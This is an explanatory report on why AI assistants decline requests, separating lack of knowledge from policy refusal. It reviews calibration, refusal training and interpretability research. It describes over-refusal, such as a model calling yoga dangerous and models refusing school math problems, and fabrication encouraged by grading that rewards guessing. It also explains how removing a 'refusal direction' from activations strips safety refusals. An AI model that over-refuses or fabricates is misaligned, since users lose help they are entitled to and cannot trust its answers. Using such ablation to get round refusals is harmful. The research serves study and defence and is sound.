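# Declining from ignorance and declining on policy grounds in AI assistants

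## What it means for an assistant to decline

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of writing and then generate text piece by piece. Sometimes an assistant declines a request, meaning that it withholds what the user asked for. The model may lack the answer, or a rule may forbid giving it. A user would want to look elsewhere in the first case and drop the matter in the second, but the reply often doesn't make clear which case applies.

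An assistant can reply "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" either because it doesn't have the answer or because its rules count against giving it. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses question templates such as "How can I find the phone number for ...?", filled in two ways. If the name belongs to an invented person, no number exists and the assistant has nothing to give. A real private individual probably does have a number, but privacy rules count against helping anyone find it.

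People also struggle to tell why an assistant declined. For *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024), four people labelled 501 refusals from public datasets by reason. All four agreed on a single reason in only 27 percent of cases. The sample deliberately favoured unusual examples, so ordinary refusals are probably easier to classify, but the researchers attributed part of the disagreement to replies that gave no clear reason.

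Epistemic abstention is declining because the model lacks the knowledge or evidence to answer reliably. Policy refusal is declining because a safety, legal or other rule says the request should not be fulfilled. Son and colleagues call these knowledge-based and safety-based refusal, while von Recum and colleagues call them "cannot" and "should not" refusals. "Policy" is broader than "safety". Von Recum and colleagues' "should not" category includes copyright, privacy, sexual content and the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a business gives the assistant before any user arrives. For example, a bank's assistant that declines to discuss football is making a policy refusal, even though the topic poses no safety risk.

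### The two reasons side by side

Whether the model knows the answer and whether the rules allow it to answer are separate questions, so together they form a grid of four cases. The examples below involving two novels and a lock come from test questions in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026).

| | The rules allow an answer | The rules forbid an answer |
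|---|---|---|
| **The model knows** | Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*? The assistant should answer. | How do I pick the lock on a front door? Policy refusal. |
| **The model does not know** | Who wrote *Starlight Reverie*? (The novel is invented.) Epistemic abstention. | What is this private person's phone number? (It never appeared in the training text.) **Both reasons hold.** |

Here, a model "knows" an answer if it reliably gives the right one when it tries. Many questions fall in between, such as those it gets right on six attempts out of ten. "Forbid" is also imprecise because rules vary by setting, and a locksmiths' training college might well allow the question about the lock.

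One way to tell the cells apart is to ask what would change the reply. Access to a search engine can turn an epistemic abstention into an answer, but it should not change a policy refusal. A rule change does the reverse. In the bottom right cell, where both reasons apply, both changes are needed. A reply that gives only one reason is therefore true but misleading, because a user who resolves that problem still won't get an answer.

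Some requests are both beyond a model's ability and against its policy. Von Recum and colleagues give the example of a user asking for a graphic image from a model that cannot draw, and they conclude that no intuitive set of categories will prevent such overlaps. Other cases are less clear. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for details such as the fifth word of a given chapter of a Harry Potter novel. Several OpenAI and Google models often declined, mostly on copyright grounds. But a word at an exact position is also hard to recall, and the copyright refusals don't show which of these models may have known it.

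### Cases that fit neither kind neatly

Plenty of questions deserve something other than a straight answer although the model is not short of knowledge and no rule stands in the way. The most widely used map of the whole territory comes from Wen, Yao and colleagues, in *Know Your Limits*, a survey published in 2025. They look at each request from three perspectives:

- **Query.** Can anyone answer the question as it stands?
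- **Model knowledge.** Is this particular model likely enough to get it right?
- **Human values.** Would an answer compromise safety, privacy, fairness or some other value?

The survey expresses this as a formula. For a request x and a possible reply y, three scores run from 0 to 1: a(x) for how answerable the request is, c(x, y) for the model's confidence in the reply, and h(x, y) for how well the request and reply fit human values. A refusal score r(x, y) equals 1 (decline fully) if any of the three is 0, and 0 (answer) if all three are 1. For other values, the designer chooses a rule for combining the scores, and the assistant may decline in part, for example by giving a caveat and then a guess. Because the formula combines three scores into one, the reason for declining is lost: the refusal score doesn't show which input was low.

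Ambiguous questions belong to the query perspective. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" has more than one right answer because more than one film has that title. A model may know every date and still do best to ask which film the user means. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, a collection of over 35,000 unanswerable questions, give a case with higher stakes: a dog's owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram and leaves out the dog's weight. Their test set leaves policy refusals aside and divides the remaining reasons for not answering into six scenarios, which may overlap:

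- nobody knows the answer;
- the question rests on a false premise;
- the answer may have changed since training;
- the answer depends on personal viewpoint;
- the surrounding context lacks a needed detail;
- the user's intention is unclear.

Declining for lack of an ability is harder to classify, because a text-only model that declines to draw a picture is not ignorant of anything. Wen and colleagues count a model's capabilities under model knowledge, and von Recum and colleagues have separate "cannot" categories for missing skills and for missing channels such as images or sound. Under either scheme, this kind of declining is closer to epistemic abstention than to policy refusal, because a more capable model would do the task.

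The schemes classify impossible questions differently. No person or machine could say, for example, who will win an election ten years from now. Wen and colleagues put such questions under the query, since the problem is in the question itself, while von Recum and colleagues put them under missing information, alongside gaps in the training data. The difference matters to users because a stronger model might fill a gap in the training data, but no model can answer an impossible question. The schemes differ even more on questions about the assistant's own opinions. The survey treats them as a matter of human values, and AbstentionBench lists subjective questions among those without a definite answer.

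### Four errors

An assistant can go wrong by answering or by declining.

Fabrication, often called hallucination, is when a model gives a confident answer that it has no basis for. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The other error an assistant can make by answering is harmful compliance, in which it fulfils a request that the rules forbid. The same answer can involve both errors. For example, an assistant that invents a phone number for a real person reveals nothing private about them, but may lead a harasser to call a stranger.

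Over-abstention is epistemic abstention on a question the model could have answered correctly. Over-refusal is a policy refusal of a request the policy allows. A common example is a programmer who asks how to "kill" a stuck process and gets a warning about violence. Son and colleagues measured over-refusal on XSTest, a test set that includes harmless but alarming-sounding prompts like this one. Among three small open models from 2024, Llama-3-8B refused 26 percent of the harmless prompts, Qwen2.5-7B 35 percent and Gemma-2-9B 83 percent.

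Over-abstention is harder to count, because someone would have to press the model for an answer each time it declined and check it. On trivia questions, the same Llama model answered 63 percent correctly and 20 percent incorrectly, and declined the remaining 17 percent. These figures don't show how many of the declined questions it could have answered correctly. Papers also use the terms differently. Itai and colleagues report an "over-abstention rate" for unclear, unknown and harmful subject matter alike, so their term covers over-refusal too.

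### Calibration

If an assistant is to decline when it does not know, something has to register how likely it is to be right. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues borrow the usual comparison with a weather forecaster: on the days with a 30 percent forecast, it should rain about 30 percent of the time. In symbols, for every level of confidence p,

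P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p.

The common measure of departures from this is expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, with each bin counting in proportion to the number of answers in it:

expected calibration error = Σ (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

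Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it reports 90 percent confidence and gets 45 right, which is 75 percent. On the other 40 it reports 50 percent confidence and gets 20 right, which is 50 percent. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or nine percentage points.

Suppose an assistant that would get 65 of 100 questions right declines whenever its confidence is below 80 percent. It withholds 40 answers, 20 of which would have been right, so it has over-abstained 20 times. Of the 60 answers it gives, 15 are wrong. Better calibration would help to set the cut-off, but it is not sufficient. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem point out in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) that a constant guess can be perfectly calibrated. A model that reported 65 percent confidence on all 100 questions and got the same 65 right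 would have a calibration error of zero, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which questions to decline.

The measure also depends on how many bins the researcher picks, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues prefer the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A lower score is better. On their four-option questions, blind guessing with a stated confidence of 25 percent would score 0.1875 on average. Five of their 15 models did worse. The researchers scored every refusal as a random guess at 25 percent confidence, so a model that declined over copyright was treated the same as one that said it was uncertain.

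### The stages of training

Developers build an assistant in stages. In pretraining, they adjust a model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it better predicts an enormous body of text. The model gets nearly all of its factual knowledge from this stage. After pretraining, it continues documents well but does not consistently answer requests, let alone decline them.

Fine-tuning on examples continues the training with requests paired with sample replies, and the model learns to produce similar ones. Some of the sample replies are refusals; von Recum and colleagues collected and labelled 8,650 refusals from public datasets. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. The scores may reflect which replies people prefer or an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct. These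 two stages together are called post-training. They can disturb calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning but matched it less closely afterwards.

### Tools for looking inside a model

The wording of a reply is a poor guide to why an assistant declined, so researchers also examine the computation behind it. Son and colleagues report that the two kinds of declining overlap inside models but remain partly distinct. Researchers disagree about how much they overlap, and the disagreement depends on a few tools.

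A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the text. Qwen3-4B, the main model in Itai and colleagues' experiments, has 36 layers, and each activation has 2,560 numbers. Each activation is therefore a point in a space with 2,560 dimensions. A direction is a line through that space along which some property varies, such as whether a request is harmful.

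The standard recipe for finding a direction is subtraction. Researchers run a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the activations of each set at one layer, and take the difference:

direction = average activation (harmful) − average activation (harmless).

This difference is the refusal direction. Applying the same method to questions about invented and real things gives a direction for missing knowledge. However, the subtraction picks up every difference between the two sets, including length, topic and style. Contrast pairs guard against this because they are matched prompts that differ only in the feature of interest, like the two about novels in the grid above.

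Cosine similarity measures how far two directions agree. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. To compute it, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both directions. With only two dimensions, a refusal direction of (2, 0) and a missing-knowledge direction of (1, 2) give 2 / (2 × √5), or about 0.45. Small values need care. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.2 is well above chance. It is also a long way from identity. (Real activations are not spread out at random, so even the chance level is only a rough guide.)

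A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations at a given layer, such as whether a question concerns something real. High accuracy means that the information is present at that layer, but does not show that the model uses it.

Steering tests for an effect on behaviour. While the model generates text, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to its activations, or subtracts it:

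new activation = old activation + m × direction.

If a positive m makes the model decline harmless requests and a negative m makes it answer harmful ones, the direction has some causal effect on whether the model declines. The method is crude, and when Itai and colleagues steered in the early layers, the output often degenerated, for instance into repetition.

In ablation, the researcher instead removes a direction, or a whole component of the network, and checks whether the behaviour remains. Any damage can change what a model does, so a fair test needs a comparison. Son and colleagues, for example, removed ten components that seemed to matter for knowledge-based refusal and compared the effect with that of removing random components.

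Unlike all of these methods, a sparse autoencoder does not start from a property that the researcher already has in mind. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large stock of features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers read the texts that activate a feature and give the feature a label, such as "unfamiliar name" or "request for a weapon". The label is their interpretation of those examples, and the feature may also respond to things that nobody has looked at.

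## How training teaches both kinds of declining

Developers teach both kinds of declining mostly in post-training, where the hard part is choosing which sample requests to pair with a reply that declines. For policy refusal, a person or another model can choose by reading the request, because all models under the same rules should respond the same way to a request such as one for help stealing documents. For epistemic abstention, the choice also depends on what the particular model knows. A model should decline to give a minor tennis player's birthplace, for example, if it can't answer correctly, even if another model can.

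### Refusals that fit any model

Training a model to refuse on policy grounds is simple. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a common method in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. They combined 20,000 ordinary requests and helpful replies with 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals written by GPT-4o, then fine-tuned three small open models on the mixture. Although refusals made up under 5 percent of the examples, the two larger models gave safe replies to more than 90 percent of harmful test prompts, and the smallest did so for about three quarters. The same refusals could be used for all three models because they didn't depend on what each model knew.

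### R-Tuning: labels from the model's own answers

A set of "I don't know" examples cannot travel between models in this way. If a model could have answered the question, the example teaches over-abstention. Giving the correct answer every time has its own cost, according to Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*: a model that trains only on correct answers, including answers to questions beyond its knowledge, learns to guess. Their method, an early and influential one, derives the labels from the model itself:

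1. Put every question in a training set to the model once.
2. Compare each reply with the answer key. Questions the model got right go into a "certain" set and the rest into an "uncertain" set.
3. Write out each question with its correct answer, then ask whether the model is sure it answered accurately from its own knowledge. Add "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain set.
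4. Fine-tune the model on the result.

The trained model gives an answer and then states how sure it is, so it declines only in the sense that a developer can withhold the answers it marks as unsure. A variant closer to ordinary declining replaces the correct answer to each uncertain question with one of 16 stock phrases, such as "I'm not sure", "There is much debate" and "It is impossible to know". Some of these phrases describe the world rather than the model's own knowledge. After this training, a model replied that it was impossible to know where Hippolyte Le Bas died. The model was right to decline, but the reason it gave was false, since he is known to have died in Paris.

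The variant made the model's answers more accurate but produced fewer correct answers than ordinary fine-tuning. On a set of factual questions called ParaRel, LLaMA-7B fine-tuned with the variant answered 44 percent of the questions and got 86 percent of those right, or 38 percent of all the questions. The same model, fine-tuned in the ordinary way on correct answers, answered everything and got 64 percent right. Before any fine-tuning, it had scored 38 percent, the same as with the variant. Ordinary fine-tuning evidently made many more questions of this type answerable, perhaps by teaching the expected form of an answer, and the variant gave up that gain.

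A single attempt is also a rough test of knowledge. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions will get about a quarter of them right, and those questions will go into the "certain" set. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried asking each question ten times and marking the half with the most varied answers as unsure, a method that needs no answer key. They scored both versions on how well the model's confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones. Repeated asking did better in all six comparisons on ParaRel but in only two of six on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

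R-Tuning carried over to questions unlike those in training. After R-Tuning, LLaMA-7B declined 99 percent of questions about made-up concepts, such as the lifespan of a nonexistent animal, compared with 21 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. That test set holds only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100 percent. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies the method to models that consult retrieved documents, where the label has to reflect what the model can answer using those documents.

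### CRaFT: labels that allow for change

Labels of this kind tend to make a model decline too often. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, cite an earlier experiment in which accuracy on the trivia set TriviaQA fell from 45 to 29 percent after such training. They call the problem over-refusal (over-abstention in this report's terms) and trace it to two conflicts in the training data.

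Zhu and colleagues describe two conflicts in this training. Static conflict occurs when two questions produce nearly the same activations in the model, but it happened to get one right and the other wrong. The first question keeps its answer as the training label and the second is labeled "I don't know", so the training pulls similar activations in opposite directions. Dynamic conflict occurs because fine-tuning changes which questions a model can answer, while the labels still describe the model as it was at the start. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on questions it already answered well. Although this extra training contained little that was new to the model, it improved on 69 percent of the MMLU questions where it had given the right option less than a 50 percent probability. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, only about 12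 percent of the weak questions improved, so the problem seems to be far worse for multiple-choice questions.

Their method, CRaFT, tries to remove both conflicts before the real training starts.

1. **Measure correctness and certainty.** For open questions, the model answers ten times. Correctness is the share of answers that match the key, and certainty is how similar the ten answers are to one another. For multiple choice, correctness is the probability on the right option, and certainty is high when the probability sits on few options.
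2. **Rehearse.** Fine-tune a copy of the model on the questions with the highest correctness and certainty. Measure again, and record how much correctness changed on every question.
3. **Sort.** Questions above a correctness cut-off keep their answers. Those below it become candidates for "I don't know" only if correctness fell during the rehearsal. The rest drop out of the data, since the model may be about to learn them.
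4. **Select.** Keep the most certain of the answered questions and the least certain of the candidates, and change the candidates' answers to "I don't know".
5. **Train.** Fine-tune the original model, not the copy, on this selection.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and the model gets a question right on two attempts out of ten. If it gets five right after the rehearsal, the question drops out. If it gets one right, the question may receive the label "I don't know". However, the label goes first to the candidates the model is least certain about. A question that it answers wrongly in the same way every time ranks last, so training mostly skips the model's most consistent mistakes.

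The results for Llama-3-8B, in percent of all questions, show what the method buys and what it costs:

| | MMLU: right | wrong | declined | TriviaQA: right | wrong | declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8 | 33.1 | 0.1 | 66.8 | 33.2 | 0.0 |
| Told it may say "I don't know" | 50.0 | 17.0 | 33.0 | 53.9 | 20.8 | 25.3 |
| Trained on correctness labels only | 63.9 | 21.6 | 14.5 | 45.4 | 13.2 | 41.4 |
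| CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 37.1 | 43.5 | 10.9 | 45.6 |

CRaFT produced the fewest errors on both sets, but it also gave fewer right answers than the simpler training it was meant to improve on, so it is hard to call it a cure for over-abstention. Zhu and colleagues rank it first because of their scoring measure, which amounts to the share of right answers minus a fixed multiple of the share of wrong ones. That multiple is the original model's ratio of right to wrong answers, about 2 here, so each error cancels about two right answers. On Natural Questions, a set of search queries not used in training, CRaFT scored close to zero on this measure, and telling the model that it could decline did better.

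### The incentive to guess

Whether CRaFT is an improvement depends on how many right answers one would give up to avoid a wrong one. Most tests of language models score a wrong answer the same as declining to answer, so under their scoring it isn't worth giving up any. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a large part of why fabrication persists.

Their account starts with pretraining. Grammar and spelling follow patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, so a model can only learn a birthday from text that mentions it. The researchers prove, for a simplified setting, that the rate of fabrication after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the text has no errors and includes many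 admissions of ignorance.

Post-training could correct this, but developers compare models on tests that typically give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". On such tests, any guess that could be right scores higher on average than declining, even a random birthday with a 1 in 365 chance. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading guide "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer containing a fabrication.

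They propose to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. Declining still earns 0. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. At 90 percent confidence, answering earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average. At 60 percent it loses 0.6 points, and at exactly 75 percent it breaks even. (The 2025 paper lists the penalty for this threshold as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of two thirds.)

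The model in the earlier calibration example got 45 of 60 questions right in one group and 20 of 40 in the other. Under right-or-wrong grading, it scores 65 if it answers everything and 45 if it declines the weaker group, so answering everything is the better strategy. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, declining the weaker group becomes the better strategy, even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed. It then scores 45 − 15 × 3 = 0, compared with 65 − 35 × 3 = −40 for answering everything.

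*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which four leading models of late 2025 each answered 4,326 factual questions twice and declined whenever the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from 44 to 14 percent, but right answers also fell, from 49 to 42 percent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the same precaution improved the score of all four models at every penalty for wrong answers above zero. Stating the rule was not enough by itself. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, so they would have done better by declining every question.

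The arithmetic is correct, but the link between test scores and a model's habits is less certain, because neither paper reports training one model under each scoring rule and comparing the results. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data and methods with these scores in mind, which is plausible. In a plain-language summary for OpenAI, they write that evaluations encourage guessing without directly causing hallucinations. The argument is stronger where a right-or-wrong check also supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, since training then adjusts the model to raise that score.

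Safety tests, by contrast, give a model a better score when it refuses a larger share of harmful requests. A developer who follows the usual tests will therefore see them reward declining on policy grounds and mostly penalize declining from ignorance.

### Where the two signals can merge

A model could in principle learn the two kinds of declining as separate skills, but their training signals might be mixed in several places.

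The two kinds of declining share opening words. To track refusals during training, Lu and colleagues added up the probabilities of a fixed list of replies. The list includes "I cannot" and "It is illegal", but also "I do not have access to", which could just as naturally begin an admission of ignorance. Openings matter because a model writes each piece of text based on what it has already written. Lu and colleagues analyse only the first piece of each reply because earlier work found that it largely determines whether the model refuses. Training a model to open with "I cannot" on harmful requests may therefore also make it more likely to plead ignorance elsewhere, but none of these studies tested this.

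The people and programs that grade replies often see only the text. In research, both studies of over-refusal discussed below detect refusals by looking for set words or phrases, so "Sorry, I cannot find that date" could count the same as "Sorry, I cannot help with that". A right-or-wrong grader gives both replies zero. Human raters who compare replies for reinforcement learning probably also struggle to tell the two kinds apart, since von Recum and colleagues' labellers rarely agreed on the reason for a refusal. If graders reward both kinds alike, training does little to teach the model to keep them apart, though this too is conjecture.

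The claim that safety examples far outnumber knowledge examples has the weakest support. It may well be true of commercial assistants, because policy refusals are easy to write in bulk and can be reused for the next model, whereas "I don't know" labels require new measurements for each model. But none of these studies counts the two kinds in a commercial training set. Research mixtures vary with their purpose. Lu and colleagues deliberately added 1,000 safety refusals and no set of knowledge-based ones, while Zhu and colleagues used four "I don't know" examples for every ordinary answer.

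### How refusals spread to harmless requests

There is much better evidence that refusals learned on harmful requests spread to harmless ones. Lu and colleagues tracked the probability of a refusal on three prompts while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B, their smallest model. One prompt asked about terminating people the user dislikes, one about eliminating jobs at a company, and one about how a hurricane forms. The probability for the hurricane question should have stayed near zero, but it reached about 10 percent in the early and middle phases of training. That figure comes from a single prompt on a very small model, but a later run with 300 ordinary prompts also showed a sharp rise.

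Their explanation rests on how training changes a model. Each step adjusts the parameters slightly to make the desired reply more likely. For any prompt, one can calculate how the output would respond to a small change in each parameter, a list of numbers called the gradient. If two prompts have similar gradients, an adjustment made for one also moves the other. Roughly,

change in refusal probability on prompt x′ ∝ K(x′, x),

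where x is the harmful prompt in training and K is the similarity between the two prompts' gradients. Using 25 prompts of each type, Lu and colleagues found that K between harmful and merely alarming-sounding prompts was high at the start and stayed high throughout. Fine-tuning taught the models to refuse without teaching them to tell the two apart.

They then tested the explanation by adding a stage before the refusal training. This stage separates the middle-layer activations of harmful prompts from those of prompts that only sound alarming. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts built to provoke refusals, the share that Qwen2.5-7B answered rose from 34 to 71 percent, while its safety score fell only from 95 to 94 percent. Mixing the same alarming-sounding prompts, with helpful replies, into the ordinary training data raised the share to only 53 percent. The extra stage somewhat lowered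 Llama-3-8B's accuracy on general knowledge tests.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, found that most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. Someone who asks for help creating a fake testimonial video also uses the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video", and fine-tuning teaches the model to associate refusal with those phrases too. The researchers call these harmless phrases refusal triggers. To isolate them, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request without the harmful intent, so that a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening a filing cabinet legally and securely. They also produced three sets of paraphrases, each further from the original.

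Before training, a version of Llama 3 that other developers had altered to refuse very little declined 4 percent of the rewritten requests. After training on a weighted mixture of refusals and helpful replies, it declined 71 percent of them, and 45 percent of the most distant paraphrases. Training on refusals alone made it decline nearly everything at every distance, which shows how readily refusal spreads when the training includes no helpful replies.

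Helpful examples limit over-refusal best when they resemble the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 generic helpful examples with a matched set of just 248 built from the triggers. The altered Llama 3 refused 96 percent of a standard set of school math problems after training with the generic set, but only 1 percent with the matched set. However, the matched training left the model less safe. It complied with 8 percent of one set of harmful requests, compared with 1 percent after the generic training. Lu and colleagues used a similar collection of generic examples and report no refusal rate close to 96 percent. The two studies started from different models and balanced the refusals differently, and neither shows which of these differences explains the gap.

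Both studies attribute the problem to similarity between prompts that deserve different replies, as do Zhu and colleagues in their account of static conflict. The remedy is easier for policy refusal, because a harmful request and a similar harmless one differ in their wording, and a developer can write examples that show the difference. Two trivia questions of the same form, however, may differ only in whether the model has learned the answer. A policy refusal that spreads to harmless requests can also look like ignorance. A user who asks for help with a school mathematics problem and gets "Sorry, I cannot" will probably conclude that the assistant can't do the sum.

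## How models represent harmful requests and unanswerable questions

To decline for the right reason, a model needs an internal signal that the request is harmful or that the model lacks the answer, and that signal has to affect the reply. Researchers have found both signals, mostly in open models, whose activations anyone can examine. But the signals don't reliably affect the reply, since models sometimes refuse requests that their activations indicate are harmless and often answer questions that their activations indicate are unanswerable.

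### The refusal direction

Much of this research starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a refusal direction in 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded its activations between the end of the request and the start of the reply. For each layer and token position, they subtracted the average harmless activation from the average harmful one to get a candidate direction. They then tested the candidates on 32 more requests of each type and kept the one that best controlled refusal while otherwise changing the model's behaviour little.

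They then ran two tests. In the first, they added the chosen direction to the activations at the layer it came from while the models processed 100 harmless requests. The models refused these requests, which they would normally answer. Gemma 7B, asked for three physical benefits of yoga, declined on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

In the second test, they removed the direction at every layer and position:

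x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂,

where x is an activation, r̂ is the direction rescaled to length 1, and r̂ · x measures how far the activation extends along it. With only two dimensions and r̂ = (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and without the direction they refused far fewer. So adding the direction is enough to produce a refusal, and refusals of harmful requests normally depend on it.

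Like the studies of over-refusal, Arditi and colleagues detected refusals by set phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". An admission of ignorance could contain the same phrases, so this method could count epistemic abstention as policy refusal. There may also be more than one direction that controls refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

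### Harmfulness and refusal come apart

The refusal direction could represent "this request is harmful", "decline this request" or a mixture of the two. The models refused nearly all of the harmful requests and answered nearly all of the harmless ones, so the two sets used in the subtraction differed in both harmfulness and refusal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a direction for harmfulness that differs from the one for refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction can lead a model to treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without reversing its judgment about harm. If that holds for Gemma 7B, the model may have begun the yoga reply as a refusal without judging the request dangerous, then written a reason to fit the refusal.

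Zhao and colleagues also found that a model may internally represent an instruction as harmless and refuse it anyway. Over-refusal can therefore arise either because a model misclassifies a harmless request as harmful or because it classifies the request correctly and still refuses. Better detection of harm would help only in the first case.

How separate the harmfulness and refusal directions look depends on which prompts researchers use and where in the text they measure. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studies GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before replying. The cosine similarity between harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal further downstream was only 0.16, which supports separate encoding. In another comparison, a refusal direction and a harm direction had a cosine of 0.977 at the end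 of the instruction, but both came from overlapping sets of prompts, and Reblitz-Richardson treats the result as close to tautological. The cosine was 0.49 within the model's written reasoning, where the overlap is smaller.

A multilingual model shows the same separation by another method. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compares the harm direction with the change in activations that accompanies a refusal. The cosine between them stayed within 0.10 of zero at every layer. The signal for harm appears in the middle layers, while the change that accompanies refusal is largest in the late ones: its length grows from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. (Activations generally grow with depth, so this overstates the contrast somewhat.)

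The causal evidence is weaker than the geometric evidence. When Reblitz-Richardson added a harm direction to Qwen2.5-14B's activations, 33 percent of the model's judgments flipped. A similar test on Llama-3.1-8B flipped 23 percent, but the effect disappeared in a stricter version that compared the harm direction with random directions of equal strength.

Models may also differ in what information a refusal depends on. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of matched requests, copied part of the activation from one to the other, and measured how much of the full effect this reproduced. In OLMo-3-7B, copying the part that represents moral content reproduced 66 percent of the effect on the model's moral judgments but only 24 percent of the effect on refusal. A single harm direction reproduced 33 percent of the effect on refusal, so refusal in this model seems to depend more on a narrow cue for harm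 than on a broad assessment of right and wrong. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying the moral part reproduced most of both effects. The OLMo result comes from 42 pairs, too few to rule out that the gap between judgment and refusal is due to chance.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Finding a signal for missing knowledge requires a different comparison, between things a model can recall facts about and things it can't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) collected basketball players, films, cities and songs, and had two of Google's Gemma 2 models complete statements about them, such as one naming the director of *12 Angry Men*. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

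The researchers then used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active at the end of the name in one group but not in the other. To find features for unknown items, they scored each feature as follows:

separation score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it.

A feature that was active on 85 percent of unknown names and 5 percent of known ones would score 0.8. The features that worked best across all four types of item were in the middle layers. One feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another on "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*. The researchers also tried 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. The features for unknown names were active more often on those titles, and the features for known names less often, which suggests that the features don't just detect odd spellings.

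To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown items. The unaltered model declined some of them. Amplifying the "unknown" feature made it decline almost all of them, whatever the type of item, and removing the feature's direction from the model made it decline much less often. Amplifying the "known" feature reduced declining only slightly. The intervention was large, since the added vector was about twice as long as the activation. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

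Amplifying the "unknown" feature also made the model decline questions about famous people. When asked where LeBron James was born, it replied that it couldn't provide "real-time information, including personal details like birthplaces". A user could easily mistake this for a privacy rule, although the researchers had only amplified a signal for unfamiliar names. They used set phrases to detect "knowledge refusal", where the model cites a lack of information or database access rather than safety. Such phrases can be ambiguous, as the LeBron James reply shows.

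The "unknown" feature also seems to interfere with recall. Language models have components called attention heads that copy information from one position in the text to another, and some of them retrieve facts from the position of a name. Amplifying the "unknown" feature made these heads attend less to the name, so the steered model may have declined the question about LeBron James partly because it could no longer retrieve the answer.

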